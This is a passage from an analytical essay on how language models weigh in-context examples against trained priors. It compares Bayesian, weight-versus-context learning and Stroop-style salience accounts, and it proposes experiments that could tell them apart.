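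A real biography would rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so prompts that do this differ from the training documents. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about the concept than the odd format obscures. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that this distribution includes the concept.

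For two candidate tasks $A$ and $B$ and independent examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_N)}{P(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_N)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid B)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior odds. The first term on the right is the prior odds, and the rest are likelihood ratios, which measure how much better $A$ explains each example than $B$ does.

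Take the film reviews with flipped labels. Let $A$ be "the labels are swapped" and $B$ "the labels have their usual meanings". Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 against a swap, and each flipped example is four times as likely under $A$. (The ratio is not larger because a few labels in any dataset are simply wrong.)

| Flipped examples | Posterior odds of a swap | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
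| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 20% |
| 5 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 6 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 8 | 66 | 98% |

The evidence outweighs the prior at the fifth example. The probability hardly moves at first and then rises quickly, although each example multiplies the odds by the same factor of 4. A prior 64 times as strong would delay the crossover by three examples, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of this equation to real models. In practice each further example counts for less than the one before, so they let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. Steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds:

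$$\log \text{odds} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the log prior odds, $m$ is the strength of steering and $a$ its effect, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the value of new examples declines. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $b = -4$. Without steering, the crossover comes when $\sqrt{N} = 4$, after 16 examples. If $b$ is $-8$ instead, it comes after 64. If $b$ is $-4$ and steering adds 2 to the log odds, it comes after 4.

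They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with examples of a persona the model rarely adopts unprompted, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. The model answered yes or no to statements the persona might make. At steering strengths not used to fit the equation, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. A task with permuted sentiment labels gave similar results.

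The fit is impressive, but the circularity problem applies here too. Bigelow and colleagues estimated $b$ from the same kind of behaviour that the equation explains, so calling a prior strong partly just means that it took many examples to overcome. With no examples and no steering, the log-odds equal $b$, so researchers could test the equation more strictly by measuring $b$ for a new persona first and then predicting its crossover using values of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from other personas. The equation also fits averages over many prompts better than it fits raw responses, and a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individual cases.

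Other evidence suggests that models are at best approximately Bayesian. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian model's predictions should not drift on average as it generates more data from them. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that this held for short sequences but failed for longer ones.

The Bayesian account is most persuasive when it explains apparent failures. Goworek and Dubossarsky say the sentence they inserted after a redefinition changes how the model interprets the instruction, not whether it complies. If so, a model that writes "mouse" has interpreted the task differently, and a trained habit has not overridden the instruction.

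### Learning in weights and learning in context

The Bayesian account takes the prior as given. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, offer a way to explain how strong the prior becomes. They start from the contrast between in-context learning and the slower, more lasting changes that training makes to the weights.

Researchers trained transformers to sort items with two features into two categories. A network that could learn only through its weights did better when the categories were mixed, because when all of one category came first, learning the other overwrote it. They then trained a network on many sorting tasks until it could solve new ones from examples in the prompt, with its weights frozen. This network learned better in context when it saw one category at a time, as people do when a simple rule defines the categories.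 The benefit is less surprising given that the training tasks had presented the categories that way.

Learning from context and learning in the weights trade off. A network that can already get the right answer from the context makes few errors, so training changes its weights very little. This suggests a test with two models trained on the same refusals, one with a written safety policy in every training prompt and one without. When neither prompt includes the policy, the model trained with it should be less likely to refuse, because it could rely on the context during training.

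A model's weights do not change while it answers a prompt, so the trade-off cannot itself explain how the context overrides a trained disposition. Russin and colleagues explain this by attention, which lets a transformer pick out the relevant parts of the context. In their account, a model follows the context to the extent that its training made doing so useful, and it needs no separate monitor.

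*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) connects this idea with the Bayesian one. It describes behaviour as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, which covers only the tasks seen in training, and a generalising predictor, which covers the whole range those tasks came from. More varied training shifts the weight towards the generalising predictor. This could explain why training on arbitrary labels helped models follow flipped labels they had never seen.

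### Stroop interference without control

A third rival explanation disputes the usual psychological account of the Stroop effect. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* (Algom and Chajut, 2019) argues that the effect arises because the words in most experiments are easier to tell apart than the colours. Stroop's participants took 41 seconds to read 100 words in black and 63 to name 100 coloured squares. When the words were coloured, reading them took 43 seconds and naming their colours took 110. When experimenters adjust the fonts and colours so that the words are as easy to tell apart as the colours, the effect disappears. If the colours are easier to tell apart, they interfere with reading, even though the words remain perfectly legible.

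Algom and Chajut avoid circularity by measuring salience on tasks without conflict, such as naming the colour of the word "table". Across 35 published results, the words' advantage on these tasks correlated at 0.78 with the size of the Stroop effect.

They also point to a flaw in the usual design. With four words and four colours, a typical experiment shows each congruent pair nine times and each incongruent pair three times, so that half of the 72 trials are congruent. Each word then appears 18 times, nine of them in its own colour, so it predicts the colour 50% of the time instead of 25%. This gives people a reason to read the word. A Stroop list balanced this way will give a language model the same reason.

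The correlation of 0.78 does not favour salience over habit, because more practice at reading would also make people faster on the baseline task. The changes of font and colour are better evidence for salience, since they leave practice unchanged. But they are consistent with response competition, because a weaker input from the word would also interfere less in the 1990 network. Algom and Chajut call the results "devastating" for control theory because the effect changes while the number of incongruent items stays the same. But Botvinick and colleagues measured conflict by the activation of the responses, and a less salient word should produce less of it. The salience account does challenge the need for a monitor.

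Their complaint that researchers use "conflict" too loosely is also relevant to language models. They reserve the word for stimuli whose parts logically agree or disagree. RED in green ink qualifies because the two colour names exclude each other, but a green triangle does not. "Forest" and "hospital" cannot both be the next word, but a model can comply and object in the same answer, as Claude's soft refusals showed. Refusal may therefore involve response conflict at the first word of an answer but less over the whole answer.

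### Where the explanations differ

The rivals agree with response competition about the graded crossover. In the Bayesian account, the log-odds equal the evidence for the task minus the prior against it. This has the same form as the two-response illustration, so an S-shaped curve cannot show which is right. Salience produces a gradual shift as well. Three changes to a prompt could separate the accounts:

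| Change | Competition with monitoring | Bayesian | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same instruction several times | More override | No change | More override |
| Strengthen both sides equally | More response conflict | Same uncertainty | No change |
| Put a high-conflict item before the test item | Less interference | No change if the task is equally clear | No change |

Copying an instruction makes it more salient, but *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) shows that, on the Bayesian account, a copy adds no evidence about the task because the writer chose the wording only once. Further examples do add evidence, and independently chosen paraphrases can too.

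Models respond to repetition even when it adds no information. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) set a table of data from a government source against a conflicting one from social media. When the social media table appeared twice, every model preferred it, by an average of 30 on the paper's preference scale. A real majority of two tables had only a slightly larger effect, 34. Telling models to consider credibility weakened the effect of repetition more than the effect of a real majority.

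A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that repetition is evidence for a model that predicts text, because a claim that appears twice in a document is more likely to appear again. This is reasonable, but if every influence of a prompt counts as evidence, no experimental result could disprove the account.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, avoided this problem by calculating the correct posterior in advance. Their prompts contained six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, but as only one if they are copies. With independent errors, an instruction to count each source once raised the mean squared error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044. Following that rule exactly gives an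 error of 0.044, so the models' original answers must have been almost exactly right. With copies, the same instruction reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030, so Haiku had presumably been counting the copies as new evidence. However, the prompts stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were, so the models could have worked out the answer explicitly, which is different from inferring a task from examples.

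Strengthening both competing responses distinguishes response conflict from uncertainty. Suppose one prompt contains one example of each of two tasks, and another contains eight of each. The posterior odds are the same, so a Bayesian model's uncertainty should be too. Under Berlyne's first requirement, conflict should be greater with eight, because both responses are more active. The test would again need a separate sign of conflict in the activations.

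Such a test must also vary the order of the examples. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence at different positions among neutral material. In four models, the evidence changed the stated belief most when it came first. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling the models to update as Bayesians did not remove such deviations from Bayesian updating.

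Some prompts already provide nearly equal evidence for two responses. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), every example has the same answer, so a model could repeat that answer or do the task, such as counting letters. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 mostly repeated the answer, while the 32-billion-parameter version did the task more often. A Bayesian would attribute this difference to different priors, and a competition theorist to a stronger task response in the larger model. Neither explanation is informative until someone measures the prior or the task response separately.

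An adjustment after conflict would be the best evidence for monitoring, because no rival explanation predicts one when the earlier items make the task equally clear. But equal clarity is hard to guarantee. If a model gave competing answers nearly equal probability before the researcher filled in the correct one, that answer was less probable than the correct answer to an easy item, and a Bayesian model may learn more from a less probable answer.

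One way around this is to test whether conflict in one task reduces interference in another, for example whether a conflicting flanker item reduces interference on a later Stroop item. Learning which task applies to the flanker item would not help the model name an ink colour, so a carry-over would be strong evidence for a general monitor. Finding no carry-over would be weaker evidence against one, because Algom and Chajut note that the adjustment typically does not generalise from one task to another in people either.
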